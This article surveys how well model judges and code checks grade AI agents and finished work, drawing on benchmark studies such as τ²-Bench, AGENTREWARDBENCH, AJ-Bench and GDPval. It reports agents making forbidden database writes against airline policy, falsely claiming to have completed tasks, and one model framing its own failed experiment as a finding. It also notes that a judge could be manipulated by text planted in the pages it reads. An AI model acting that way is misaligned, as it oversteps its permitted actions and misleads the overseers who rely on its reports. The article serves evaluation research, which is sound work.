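expected pass rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

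and collecting the terms in θ gives

expected pass rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × θ + (1 − specificity)

Lee and colleagues run this equation backwards to correct a judge's score. It also shows what happens when a team compares two agents. If the judge has the same error rates for both, the last term is identical and disappears in the subtraction:

reported gap = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true gap

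The multiplier is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a coin flip. For any judge in between, the gap shrinks but keeps its sign, so the better agent still comes out ahead if the team grades enough runs. (Below zero, the judge is wrong so systematically that the order flips.)

Equal error rates don't make the pass rates correct. Lee and colleagues show that an imperfect judge overstates low success rates and understates high ones. A judge with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity overstates rates below 50% and understates rates above it, so an agent that succeeds 90% of the time gets a pass rate of 74%. The same judge can be fine for choosing between two agents but badly misleading for deciding whether one of them succeeds at least 90% of the time.

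### A worse judge that picks the better agent

Suppose agent A truly succeeds on 60% of its runs and agent B on 57%. One judge has 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity for both agents. Another judge's only error is passing 10% of B's failures.

| | Agent A | Agent B | A's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 60.0% | 57.0% | +3.0 |
| Judge that is 80% accurate on both | 56.0% | 54.2% | +1.8 |
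| Judge that passes 10% of B's failures | 60.0% | 61.3% | −1.3 |

The error-prone judge ranks the agents correctly. The other judge makes no errors on A's runs but passes a tenth of B's failures. Because B fails 43% of its runs, this judge misjudges about 4.3% of B's runs. It is about 98% accurate across both agents but ranks B above A, so a team that chose its judge by accuracy would ship the worse agent.

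The 80% judge requires nearly three times as many runs, because a gap of 1.8 points is harder to detect than a gap of 3. But those extra runs do help, whereas with the 98% judge they would only make the team more certain of the wrong answer.

Small differences in error rates can cause this. In the example, the order flips once the judge passes more than about 7% of B's failures. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) describes a judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity on the current version of a product. If its sensitivity falls to 87% on a new version that truly succeeds 65% of the time, a real improvement of 2 percentage points looks like a loss of 0.25 points.

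Schultzberg also shows that unequal errors can shift the reported gap between two agents by no more than the difference in the judge's sensitivity or the difference in its specificity, whichever is larger. So if a team can show that neither differs by more than 3 points between the agents, a reported gap of more than 3 points has the right sign, apart from sampling error.

A single accuracy figure can't establish that a judge is neutral. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) studied an automatic scorer that combined fixed rules with a language model to detect invented claims about films, cities and scientists that don't exist. The scorer agreed with the reference labels on 92.4% of 288 responses. But among responses without invented claims, it wrongly flagged 2.6% under one kind of prompt and 33.3% under another. With only 48 responses per prompt, that difference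 could be due to chance.

In a larger check on 300 matched cases, telling a model that it surely knew the answer raised the rate of invented claims by 9.3 points over a neutral prompt, by the scorer's count. By the reference labels, the rise was only 2.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Those labels came from another language model, so the study doesn't settle which grader was right, but it shows that the choice of grader can determine whether a study finds an effect. Crayton advises validating the exact comparison a study will report.

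### Human graders are partial too

No human grader would satisfy all five claims either. Sunkavalli cites a century of research on human raters, which found that some are harsh and others lenient, that their standards drift, and that their overall impression of an essay influences their marks for separate qualities (the halo effect). Chen and colleagues found that a predictor given only the surface form of two answers could match 67.4% of the human votes on MT-Bench. People may not have voted on appearance, though, since better answers can also look different. Chehbouni and colleagues add that studies often give human graders vague instructions or leave the criteria undefined, so it isn't clear what the graders' labels measure.

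When a judge disagrees with a human label, the judge isn't necessarily wrong. Cronbach and Meehl point out that the criterion used to check a test is sometimes no more valid than the test itself. People first accepted the thermometer because it roughly matched their sense of hot and cold. It then proved more consistent than that sense and fitted a physical theory, so people now trust the thermometer when the two disagree. A judge could similarly become more accurate than the human labels it is checked against, but agreement with those labels can't show that it has. That would take outside evidence, such as whether its verdicts predict which customers come back with the same problem.

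Judges can also fairly be compared with the human graders a team could hire, and they don't always do worse. Sunkavalli found no credible evidence that judges show more of a halo effect than trained raters, but the judges differed much more in severity. On four sets of English essays, two trained raters differed by about 1% of the scale on average, while 11 judges were spread over 15% to 33% of it. Eleven graders would naturally span a wider range than two, but on a like-for-like measure the judges' spread was still 8 to 15 times as large. Swapping one judge for another therefore changes the scores much more than swapping one of those raters for the other.

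People are partial too, but that is a weaker excuse for a bias that many model judges share. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) describes an analysis in which twelve judges agreed with each other far more often than with the human voter. When all twelve chose the same response, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. One voter is a noisy reference, so this doesn't prove the judges wrong, but their unanimity is weaker evidence than agreement among twelve people with independent tastes would be.

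Human partiality doesn't excuse unequal error rates either. The pass-rate equation applies whoever does the grading, so people who pass 10% of B's failures will also put the agents in the wrong order. Human partiality also makes a judge's partiality harder to find. If the judge and the people who supply the labels both favor long replies, comparing their verdicts will show no length bias.

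## Judging agent runs: the transcript and what actually happened

A neutral judge must first measure what the decision is about. An airline choosing a support agent wants to know whether the agent leaves customers' bookings in the right state. Im describes a run in which a customer of an imaginary airline asks the agent to cancel a reservation, which the airline's policy doesn't allow. The agent cancels it anyway, leaving the booking in the wrong state. The conversation ends politely, and a judge that reads the transcript passes the run.

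Sometimes a transcript looks fine because it leaves out the deciding fact. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) mentions edits that an agent never saved and operations that failed without a visible warning. But in the airline run, the transcript included the call that cancelled the reservation, so the judge could only go wrong by not knowing the policy or not applying it. More evidence helps a judge catch unsaved edits, but it may not help a judge that misreads the evidence it already has.

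### Four graders and 2,160 runs

Im used the airline and shop tasks from τ²-Bench. Agents built on two OpenAI models attempted 90 tasks 12 times each, for 2,160 runs in total. Four automatic graders then scored every run:

| Grader | What it has to go on |
|---|---|
| Database scoring | The final database, the correct final database and a list of required actions |
| Judge | The customer's situation and the transcript, including tool calls and results |
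| Judge with policy | The same material plus the company's policy |
| Write check | Whether the task called for a change to the database, and whether the agent made one |

The judge was GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from April 2025. It graded each run twice, and a run passed if either grade was a pass. Code does both the database scoring and the write check.

This judge repeated its own verdict on 98.2% of runs but matched database scoring on only 56.2%. Database scoring passed 53.4% of the runs, so a judge that passed every run would have matched it almost as often. This judge passed about 96% of all runs, including 929 of the 1,007 that database scoring failed. Kappa, calculated from these counts, is about 0.07.

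Disagreement doesn't show which grader is wrong, so Im and a colleague labelled 120 of the runs independently. They saw the policy and the transcript, but not the graders' verdicts or the correct final database. For each run they decided whether the agent had handled the request correctly, whether it had followed the policy, and whether it had been right to change the database or leave it alone. On the first question, they initially agreed on 84% of runs, with a kappa of 0.69, and they settled their disagreements in a meeting.

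The judge matched the human labels on whether the agent had handled the request correctly in 58.4% of runs, after weighting the sample to represent all 2,160. A judge that passed every run would have matched them in 56.8%. Im gives the judge's false-pass rate as 39.9% of all runs. Only about 43% of runs were failures, so the judge passed roughly nine in ten failed runs.

The table converts Im's figures into sensitivity and specificity to make the graders easier to compare. Its last column is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, the multiplier in the reported-gap equation.

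| Grader | Good runs passed | Bad runs failed | Share of a true gap that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database scoring | 80% | 84% | 0.64 |
| Write check | 97% | 50% | 0.47 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 97% | 8% | 0.04 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 100% | 13% | 0.13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 77% | 70% | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 26% | 100% | 0.26 |

If one agent's true success rate were 10 points higher than another's, the verdicts of GPT-4.1 mini without the policy would show a lead of about 0.4 points. A tiny difference in the judge's error rates between the two agents could reverse that lead.

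### Forbidden writes and stronger judges

In 11 of the 120 labelled runs, the agent changed the database when it should not have, as in the airline case. GPT-4.1 mini passed all 11, with or without the policy.

The judges still passed most of the forbidden writes when they were given the full text. To limit the length of the prompt, Im had originally cut each tool result to 600 characters and removed the middle of transcripts longer than 12,000 characters, which affected 57 of the 120 runs. With the full text, GPT-4.1 mini passed 10 of the 11 forbidden writes, and all 11 when it also had the policy that forbade them. GPT-4.1, a larger model of the same generation, passed 9 without the policy and 10 with it.

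GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer reasoning model, did better, passing 6 of the 11 without the policy and none with it. But of the 55 runs that people had found correct in every respect, Sol failed 11 without the policy and 40 with it. The policy made the judge stricter without making it better at telling good runs from bad ones. Im doesn't establish why. A company could still use such a judge as a first filter and have people review its failures, but at these rates they would have to review about 85% of the runs.

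The write check caught all 11 without calling a model, but Im counted a run as a forbidden write only if the task called for no change and the agent made one, which is exactly what the write check detects. A fairer test is the 53 runs in which people judged the agent's decision about the database wrong in any way, including required changes that it never made. The write check caught 24 of these, and database scoring caught 40. Sol, without the policy, caught 34, and GPT-4.1 mini caught between 6 and 9, depending on what it was given. In most of the runs that the write check missed, the task called for a change, but the agent made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time.

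Neither the four original graders nor Sol judged policy compliance well. Calling every run compliant would have matched the human labels 68.8% of the time, and every automatic grader scored below that. The human labels are also least reliable for policy compliance. After a second round of labelling, the two annotators agreed on 74% of runs, with a kappa of only 0.31.

The study is limited because its main judge was small even when it was new, all the judges came from one company, and Im was one of the two annotators. There were also only 11 forbidden writes. Passing 6 of them is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about a quarter to four fifths, so the result shows that a strong judge can miss such errors but gives little idea of how often. These errors are also more likely in the airline tasks, because the policy sets so many conditions on changes. The standard agents made a forbidden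 write in 19.3% of airline runs but only 0.8% of shop runs.

A separate analysis by Advani (2026), which Im cites, gives the general pattern some support. Across 9,876 runs from the same benchmark, judges scored at most 0.65 at telling failed runs from successful ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### When the code check is wrong

Database scoring came closest to the human labels, but it marked as failures 9 of the 55 runs that people had found entirely correct. Code checks can be much stricter on tasks with many acceptable answers. *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,302 runs by four agents on websites for shopping, discussion, software development and office administration. Six researchers who work on web agents labelled the runs. A subset of the runs had two labellers, who agreed 89.3% of the time on whether the agent had succeeded.

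The benchmarks' own code checks passed only 55.9% of the runs that the experts considered successful. In one task, the user asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The check accepts only the exact string "Acadia National Park", so it would fail an agent that correctly replied that the closest park to Portland is Acadia National Park.

Code checks can also be too lenient. Im, Rabinovich and colleagues (2026) found that 8% to 17% of the database-changing calls in τ²-Bench's airline tasks broke the policy even when the final database was correct. For example, an agent may make a permitted change without first checking that the customer qualifies for it. Comparing final databases can't reveal the skipped check, or the missing confirmation in the refund example.

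Lù and colleagues also tested 12 judges, mostly built on models from 2024 and early 2025. They mainly measured *precision*, the share of passed runs that were truly successful. The best judge, based on GPT-4o, reached 69.8%, so about three in ten of its passes were wrong. The code checks reached 83.8%, but they passed far fewer of the successful runs than the judge, which passed 83.1% of them. A team might prefer the code checks for collecting clean training examples, but it has reason to distrust both methods for estimating an agent's true success rate.

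Precision also depends on how often the agents succeed. A judge with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity has a precision of 80% if agents succeed half the time, but 50% if they succeed a fifth of the time. The GPT-4o judge's precision ranged from 94.6% on basic office tasks to 63.0% on the two sets where it was lowest. That range can't be attributed to the judge alone, and the figures shouldn't be applied to today's stronger agents.

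The success rates on WebArena, one of the five benchmarks, show what these errors do to a comparison:

| Model behind the agent | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Code checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The experts put GPT-4o nine points ahead of Qwen2.5-VL, but the judge and the code checks both put Qwen2.5-VL ahead. Compared with the experts' ratings, the judge raised Qwen2.5-VL's success rate by 19 points and GPT-4o's by 8, while the code checks lowered GPT-4o's by 17 points and Qwen2.5-VL's by only 4. Each agent attempted fewer than 80 tasks, so some of this is noise, but the error in both graders seems to depend on the agent. Exact matching could well cause this if one agent tends to answer in full sentences and another gives just the name.

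Many of the judge's mistakes came from accepting the agent's own account. A user asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page. The Qwen2.5-VL agent opened the second product in the first row and wrote that it had found the right one, and the judge agreed. In another run, the user asked an agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent put it in the cart and stopped, but the judge wrote that the agent had "successfully identified and purchased" it. An agent that describes its work confidently may therefore get more false passes than one that reports its doubts, even if their work is equally good.

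### Newer models, with and without tools

*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models from late 2025 as judges of 516 agent runs, covering web research, work on files and databases, and edits to office documents. Most judges could only read the record of the run. Two models also graded the runs with tools, which let them search the web or inspect the files, database or screen as the agent had left them.

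The scores are F1, which combines precision (P) and sensitivity (R) as 2PR / (P + R):

| Judge | Reading only | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.1 | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.8 | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.8 | not tested |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.5 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5 | 61.0 | not tested |
| GPT-5 mini | 59.0 | 72.4 |

An F1 in the sixties is little evidence of a judge's skill. On a set with equal numbers of good and bad runs, a judge that passed everything would have a precision of 50% and a sensitivity of 100%, giving an F1 of 66.7. Shi and colleagues aimed for such a balance in the file and database runs. A judge that scores below 66.7 may still have some skill, because a strict judge that fails many good runs also gets a low F1.

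Tools raised each of the two models' scores by about 13 points. The gain was largest for office work, where GPT-5 mini went from 45.1 to 76.3 on slide decks. On database tasks it gained less than 2 points. This may be because a list of database commands already shows most of what an agent did, while a list of mouse clicks shows very little.

Using a better model can still improve a judge more than adding tools. Gemini 3 Pro, which could only read, scored higher than GPT-5 mini with tools. Shi and colleagues claim that their tool-using judges consistently beat the best reading-only judges, but their results support this only for DeepSeek-V3.2. They didn't test Gemini 3 Pro with tools because of the cost, so it isn't clear how much a strong model would gain from them.

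Reasoning for longer did not reliably raise a judge's score. GPT-5 mini with tools scored 72.4 at its low reasoning setting, 76.0 at medium and 73.8 at high. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored about the same with reasoning on or off, but its score rose when it was allowed more rounds of interaction with the environment, especially when the original allowance was small.

Shi and colleagues also checked the labels for the office runs by hand, because the official scripts can miss details and mislabel a run.

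### How a judge gathers its own evidence

Researchers call a judge that does its own checking *Agent-as-a-Judge*. You et al. define the term to cover more than tool use. Under their definition, the judge must carry out at least one check, such as running code, looking up a source or testing another judge's reasoning, and use the result in its verdict. Asking five models for an overall score and taking a vote doesn't qualify, because none of the models has checked anything.

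Sun and colleagues' judge works on agents that operate phones and computers. Suppose a user asks an agent to save a note with a particular text. When the agent stops, the judge goes through these steps:

1. It explores the device to learn which apps, folders and databases exist.
2. It writes the requirements. The note must contain the requested text, and the app must have saved it. A folder that the judge found while exploring is a place to look for the note, and it doesn't become an extra requirement.
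3. It picks a check. A screenshot might show the right text without showing whether the app saved it, so the next check could read the file or query the app's database.
4. The software around the judge records the source of each finding. A file or a screenshot taken after the edit is an observation. The agent's message that it has finished is only a claim, which can suggest where to look but can't establish that a requirement is met.
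5. Fixed rules produce the verdict. One observation of stored data is enough to confirm a requirement, and two separate checks must contradict it before it counts as unmet. The run passes if every mandatory requirement is met and fails if any is unmet. Otherwise the judge abstains.

Sun and colleagues compared this judge with one that sees only the material supplied to it, and with a checking script that a model writes for each task. All three used the same Gemini model. The first three columns give the share of failed runs that each one passed:

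| Test | Reading only | Model-written script | Evidence-gathering judge | Runs on which it abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone apps) | 15.4% | 16.9% | 7.7% | 18% |
| OSWorld (desktop software) | 27.9% | 25.9% | 13.9% | 22% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 24.8% | 21.7% | 5.4% | 30% |

The evidence-gathering judge also rejected about 80% of the agents' false claims to have completed a task. The scripts did badly at this on ScienceBoard, partly because a model that hasn't explored an unfamiliar program can write a script that checks the wrong place for the result.

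Some of the improvement comes from caution, because Sun and colleagues count an abstention as a fail, which can only reduce false passes. When the judge decided, it was right 89% to 95% of the time, but those may have been the easier runs. On OSWorld, it passed 71.3% of the successful runs, slightly fewer than the reading-only judge's 75.0%.

The reference labels in these tests also come from the benchmarks' code checks. On AndroidWorld, the judge could read all the stored data that the code check reads, so it could reach the same answer from the same evidence. Few companies will have this much access to the systems their agents change, and a judge limited to a screen recording has less evidence to use.

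Sun and colleagues' results on recorded runs with human labels are therefore a useful second test. Their judge could choose which frames to inspect and enlarge, but it couldn't query the machine. It was 87.2% accurate, compared with 82.2% for a judge that read the run once. On a harder subset, the figures were 70.4% and 57.4%. Running the single-pass judge ten times raised its accuracy on the harder runs by only about one point, to 58.5%, as one would expect if repetition improves reliability but not validity.

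More evidence might not have led a judge to fail the airline run. Sun and colleagues' judge derives its mandatory requirements from what the user asked for. The airline customer asked for a cancellation, so a judge that built its rubric from that request alone could query the database, find the reservation cancelled, and pass the run. Someone still has to tell the judge to grade against the policy, and Im found with GPT-5.6 Sol that supplying the policy can create a new problem.

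### Five evidence-gathering judges compared

A study by You and colleagues compared five judges that carry out their own checks with three *reasoning reward models*, models trained to reason about answers and then score or compare them. The checking judges had no consistent advantage across RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, where the judge picks the better of two prepared answers.

TIR-Judge, which can run code, did best of the five checking judges. It scored 83.7 on RM-Bench, where the three reasoning models scored between 70.4 and 73.9. On JudgeBench it scored 66.7, slightly below the best reasoning model's 67.7. The other four scored between 50.2 and 66.9 on RM-Bench, below all three reasoning models, and between 44.8 and 51.9 on JudgeBench, close to chance.

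This is a fair warning against assuming that a more elaborate judge is better, but it isn't a good test of judges for agents. The judge sees two finished answers, often with no file, database or screen to inspect, so it may have nothing useful to fetch. Some of the scores come from earlier papers, and You and colleagues produced the rest themselves. The systems also rely on different models, most with around seven or eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of checking from the effects of training and model choice. Shi and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the same model the same runs with and without tools.

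Checking also creates new ways to fail. You et al. point out that a judge can check the wrong claim, retrieve weak evidence or misread a tool's result, and then give a verdict that looks well supported. A web page or file it opens could contain text written to manipulate it. A judge with permission to change a database could also alter the outcome it is supposed to grade. Sun et al. restrict their judge to a list of read-only commands and compare the relevant data before and after the inspection. Each extra step also adds cost and delay, which matters most when a team grades live traffic or uses verdicts during training.

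### Testing a judge with damaged transcripts

A team can find some of a judge's blind spots without collecting human labels. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) starts with a transcript known to be correct, damages a copy in a controlled way, and asks the judge which is better, so the right answer is known in advance. The judge sees each pair in both orders.

KC defines nine kinds of damage:

| Part of the run | Damage |
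|---|---|
| Details of a tool call | Change a value, remove a required value, or add a meaningless one |
| Choice of tool | Swap in the wrong tool, or insert a call to one that doesn't exist |
| Course of the run | Remove a step, stop halfway, or repeat steps to make the run longer |
| Tool result | Change what the tool returned |

For the refund agent, a developer could change the item number in the return request and leave the apology and closing message unchanged. A judge that prefers the damaged copy, or can't choose between the two, gives too little weight to tool calls. The padded version tests whether the judge favors long transcripts. Separate scores for each kind of damage are more informative than an average, since a judge might detect every nonexistent tool but miss every wrong item number.

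KC reports no results on agent transcripts, so the method is promising but doesn't yet provide evidence about any judge. It also works only if the damage makes the run worse. Changing an item number does, but removing a step the agent didn't need might improve the run, so a person should check the altered copies first.

High scores on these tests wouldn't rule out the airline failure either. KC's edits mostly leave a visible fault, such as a nonexistent tool or a run that stops halfway. But when an agent makes a forbidden cancellation, every call can be valid and the conversation can make sense. To test for that, a developer would take a run in which the agent correctly refuses to cancel a reservation, rewrite it so that the agent cancels and politely confirms, and check whether the judge passes both versions when it sees each one separately.

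## Judging finished work: expert disagreement, presentation and order

A finished report is easier to inspect than an agent's transcript, because the judge can open the same file the client receives, but it is often harder to grade. Whether a refund reached a customer's card is a matter of fact, while two experienced consultants can read the same pair of market analyses and prefer different ones. Researchers who test a judge on such work therefore have to compare it with experts who don't fully agree with each other.

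### GDPval's experts and its automated grader

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, assembled 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations for OpenAI, which published 220 of them. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and the work that a professional produced in response. The public tasks took professionals nearly seven hours on average. To grade a model, an expert in the same occupation compares its work with the professional's, without labels to show who made which. (Some models gave themselves away. Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok, a model from the company xAI, occasionally called itself Grok.)

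Each comparison took an expert more than an hour. OpenAI collected nine comparisons per task for each model, so grading one model on the public tasks required 1,980 comparisons, or about 2,000 hours of expert time. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore also built a judge from GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. It can run Python while examining the two submissions, and it picks the better one or declares a tie.

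To measure agreement, they score each verdict 1 if it favours the model, 0 if it favours the professional and 0.5 for a tie. If H is the expert's score and A is the judge's,

agreement = average of (1 − |H − A|)

Opposite verdicts get no credit, and verdicts get half credit when only one of the two is a tie. A judge that called every comparison a tie would therefore score at least 50%. GPT-5 scored 65.7%, and pairs of experts scored 70.8%.

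The paper describes this as a gap of only 5 points, but the gap in accuracy is probably larger. Suppose that every comparison has a right answer, that nobody declares a tie, and that each expert independently finds the right answer with probability p. Two experts then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.708

This gives p ≈ 0.82, the expert's accuracy, so even a perfect judge would agree with an individual expert only 82% of the time. A judge with accuracy a agrees with an expert at a rate of ap + (1 − a)(1 − p), and setting that to 0.657 gives a ≈ 0.74. On these assumptions, the judge is 8 points less accurate than the expert. These figures are rough because real comparisons vary in difficulty and experts may share some mistakes. Still, close agreement rates aren't enough to conclude that a judge is nearly as good as an expert.

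Patwardhan and colleagues also had other experts judge comparisons that GPT-5 had lost to a professional. In 23% of these ratings, the new expert thought GPT-5's work was better. A team that relies on one expert per comparison would have recorded all of these as losses.

The judge agreed less with experts when it graded OpenAI's own stronger models. The paper connects this with earlier evidence that models favour their own answers. Some of the drop occurs because experts also agree less with each other about strong models, whose work is harder to tell from a professional's. But that difficulty alone doesn't easily explain why the judge came closest to the human agreement rate on other companies' models, including Claude Opus 4.1, the strongest model in the test.

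High agreement with experts on weak models is also less impressive than it looks. Experts preferred GPT-4o's work to the professional's in only 12.5% of comparisons, so a judge that always sided with the professional would have agreed with them very often on GPT-4o without examining the work.

OpenAI released the judge as an experimental service, but Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend expert graders and don't consider it a full substitute for them. They left out 12 of the 220 public tasks because the judge often couldn't grade them or was unlikely to do so reliably. It has no internet access, can run code only in Python, and handles sounds other than speech poorly. Its workspace also lacks some fonts used in the professionals' files, so it may see a worse layout than a client would. That could count against the professionals even if the judge applied the same standards to both sides.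 The 65.7% covers only cases from the remaining tasks where the judge returned a valid score.

### Agreement depends on the criterion

Experts agree more on some criteria than on others. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) had people rate short descriptions of computer code and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 at chance and 1 when agreement is perfect. Alpha was 0.81 for Java code and 0.69 for Python on whether the description covered what the code does, but 0.58 and 0.57 on conciseness. A judge that matches people equally well on both criteria is doing relatively better on conciseness, because people agree less with each other about it.

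Some of this disagreement comes from the instructions. *Multilingual Code Evaluation with LLM as a Judge* (2026) attributes conflicting human ratings of qualities such as readability and style to ambiguous guidelines. Clearer definitions should help. But people can also want different things from the same code. *Assessing Consensus of Developers' Views on Code Readability* (2024) found that developers who had all worked on one codebase largely agreed about readability, while earlier studies with more varied groups found less agreement. A company that wants a judge to apply its own standard should therefore get its labels from the people who maintain its code, since outside experts may agree on a different standard.

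Researchers often summarize agreement on numerical scores with an *intraclass correlation*, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the items rather than from differences between raters or from noise. It is 1 if raters agree perfectly and near 0 if the scores carry almost no information about the items. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) cites a convention under which anything below 0.60 is poor to moderate.

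Averaging several people's scores makes the reference more reliable. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), people rated models' interpretations of excerpts for qualitative research. The intraclass correlation for a single rating was between 0.49 and 0.55, depending on the criterion. For an average of k ratings, a standard formula converts the single-rating figure r into

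kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The average of three ratings has a reliability of 0.74 to 0.78. The square root of the reference's reliability is the upper limit on any judge's correlation with it. A judge that measured the underlying quality perfectly would correlate at 0.70 to 0.74 with one person's scores and at 0.86 to 0.88 with the average of three. A low correlation with a single reviewer may therefore reflect noise in the reviewer's scores as much as noise in the judge's.

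Models that judge whole software projects fall well short of that limit. *ICAE-Bench* (2026), a test of coding agents, has a model critic score each project from 0 to 100 on its design and on two kinds of similarity. Three graduate annotators scored 200 of the projects on the same scale. The critic's scores correlated with the annotators' average at 0.47 for design quality, 0.38 for similarity of the programming interface and 0.37 for semantic similarity, and differed from it by 12 to 18 points on average. Squared, these correlations mean that the critic's scores account for 14% to 22% of the variation in people's scores. *ICAE-Bench* therefore uses software tests to establish whether a project works, and treats the critic's scores as a diagnostic.

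Judges also disagree about code. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* (2026), four judges graded 517 coding attempts, and each judge's average kappa with the other three was between 0.39 and 0.48. The judge that made the best decisions had the lowest agreement with the others, although the differences were within the margin of error. Disagreement with other judges is not enough reason to discard a judge.

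### Grading appearance and accuracy separately

An overall verdict also combines qualities that clients value differently. Claude Opus 4.1 ranked first overall on GDPval, where experts rated its work as good as the professional's or better in 47.6% of comparisons. It was strongest on appearance, such as slide layout, while GPT-5 was strongest on accuracy, such as following instructions and calculating correctly. A finance team that only needs the right figures in a spreadsheet might sensibly choose GPT-5.

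Work can also look better without changing much in substance. More than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares. Patwardhan and colleagues gave it a prompt mostly about formatting, which included an instruction to convert its files to images and inspect them. The squares disappeared, the share of slide decks with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and experts preferred GPT-5's work 5 percentage points more often. The researchers also asked GPT-5 to check its work for correctness, so better formatting may not explain the whole gain.

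Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* keeps these qualities apart. It contains 91 tasks from four simulated business projects, each of which lasts several weeks and comes with a large collection of files. An agent has to produce spreadsheets, presentations and memos. The benchmark grades each one in three ways:

| Quality | Method | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Pass or fail on each item of a rubric | Following instructions, finding requirements hidden in the files, using the right evidence, reaching the right conclusions |
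| Analysis | Comparison with another model's submission | Thoroughness, rigour and support |
| Presentation | Comparison with another model's submission | How professional the work looks |

Suppose one agent writes a plain memo with the right sales forecast, and another writes a polished memo with a forecast based on last year's prices. A judge that gives a single preference could choose either. Separate grades show the reader that the polished memo won on presentation but failed the item on evidence. Comparison also suits presentation, because "professionally presented" is hard to score without something to compare it with, whereas a conclusion can be marked right or wrong on its own.

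Artificial Analysis then combines the three results into one *Elo* rating, a scale on which higher-rated models are expected to win more of their comparisons. The latest leaderboard has Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 1811 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 1796, with overlapping margins of error. A buyer can't tell from these ratings alone whether either model leads on correctness or on looks, so the separate scores are more useful for choosing a product.

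Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, graded models' work by hand, using rubric items on which it would evaluate an employee. In its October 2026 round, it gave six models 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. A model's score is the share of rubric items its work met. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, still count this as a failure, because Epoch would have rejected each piece of work or sent it back for revision.

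*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a later round, which again tested six models. They included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. None of the six met Epoch's standard for an employee. Hong and colleagues note that benchmarks are often limited to tasks that are easy to grade, which may help explain how a model can top the index and still fall short of that standard. The standard matters more than the ranking to a manager deciding whether to let a model do the work unsupervised.

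Two examples from October show what a model judge would have to notice to replace Epoch's staff. Fable 5.1 designed a chart too crowded to communicate its point. The layout was the substance of the task, so a judge told to ignore appearance would have missed the fault. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The write-up could look fine to anyone who didn't check the experiment's settings.

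### Changing one feature at a time

A neutral judge should ignore appearance when it isn't part of the task. Ordinary results can't show whether a judge does this. If long answers win more often, the judge may favor length, or the long answers may be better. Separating the two explanations requires an experiment that changes the length of answers without changing their quality.

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, did this with pairs of answers to 50 questions in mathematics, coding, creative writing, factual knowledge and following instructions. The procedure is the same for each feature:

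1. Prepare two versions of an answer that differ only in the feature. For formatting, one version uses Markdown, a simple markup for headings, lists and bold text, and the other puts the same content in plain prose.
2. Ask the judge which is better, and allow a tie. An unbiased judge should call a tie.
3. Where order could affect the result, show the pair again with the positions swapped, and average the two.
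4. Subtract the share of pairs won by the version without the feature from the share won by the version with it.

The score is 0 if the judge has no overall preference, +1 if it always chooses the version with the feature, and −1 if it always chooses the other. If there are no ties, a score of 0.76 means the judge chooses the version with the feature 88% of the time and the other 12%.

These are the uncorrected scores for the five judges, which date from 2024 and 2025. The last column comes from a smaller check, in which two people and the judges each chose between the Markdown and plain versions of the same 30 answers.

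| Judge | Preference for Markdown | Preference for the longer answer | Chose Markdown in the 30-pair check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 53% |
| Two people | not tested | not tested | 57% |

Formatting had the largest effect on three of the five judges and nearly tied with length for the largest effect on a fourth, Llama. A developer could therefore raise an agent's scores by adding headings and bullet points without improving the text itself.

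The two people in the human check chose Markdown only slightly more often than plain prose, and they agreed on just 53% of the pairs, barely more than chance. This suggests that readability, which would be a legitimate reason to prefer Markdown, doesn't fully explain the judges' preference. But two people are very few, and one of them was Soumik. A third volunteer was excluded for choosing "Response 1" for all 30 pairs.

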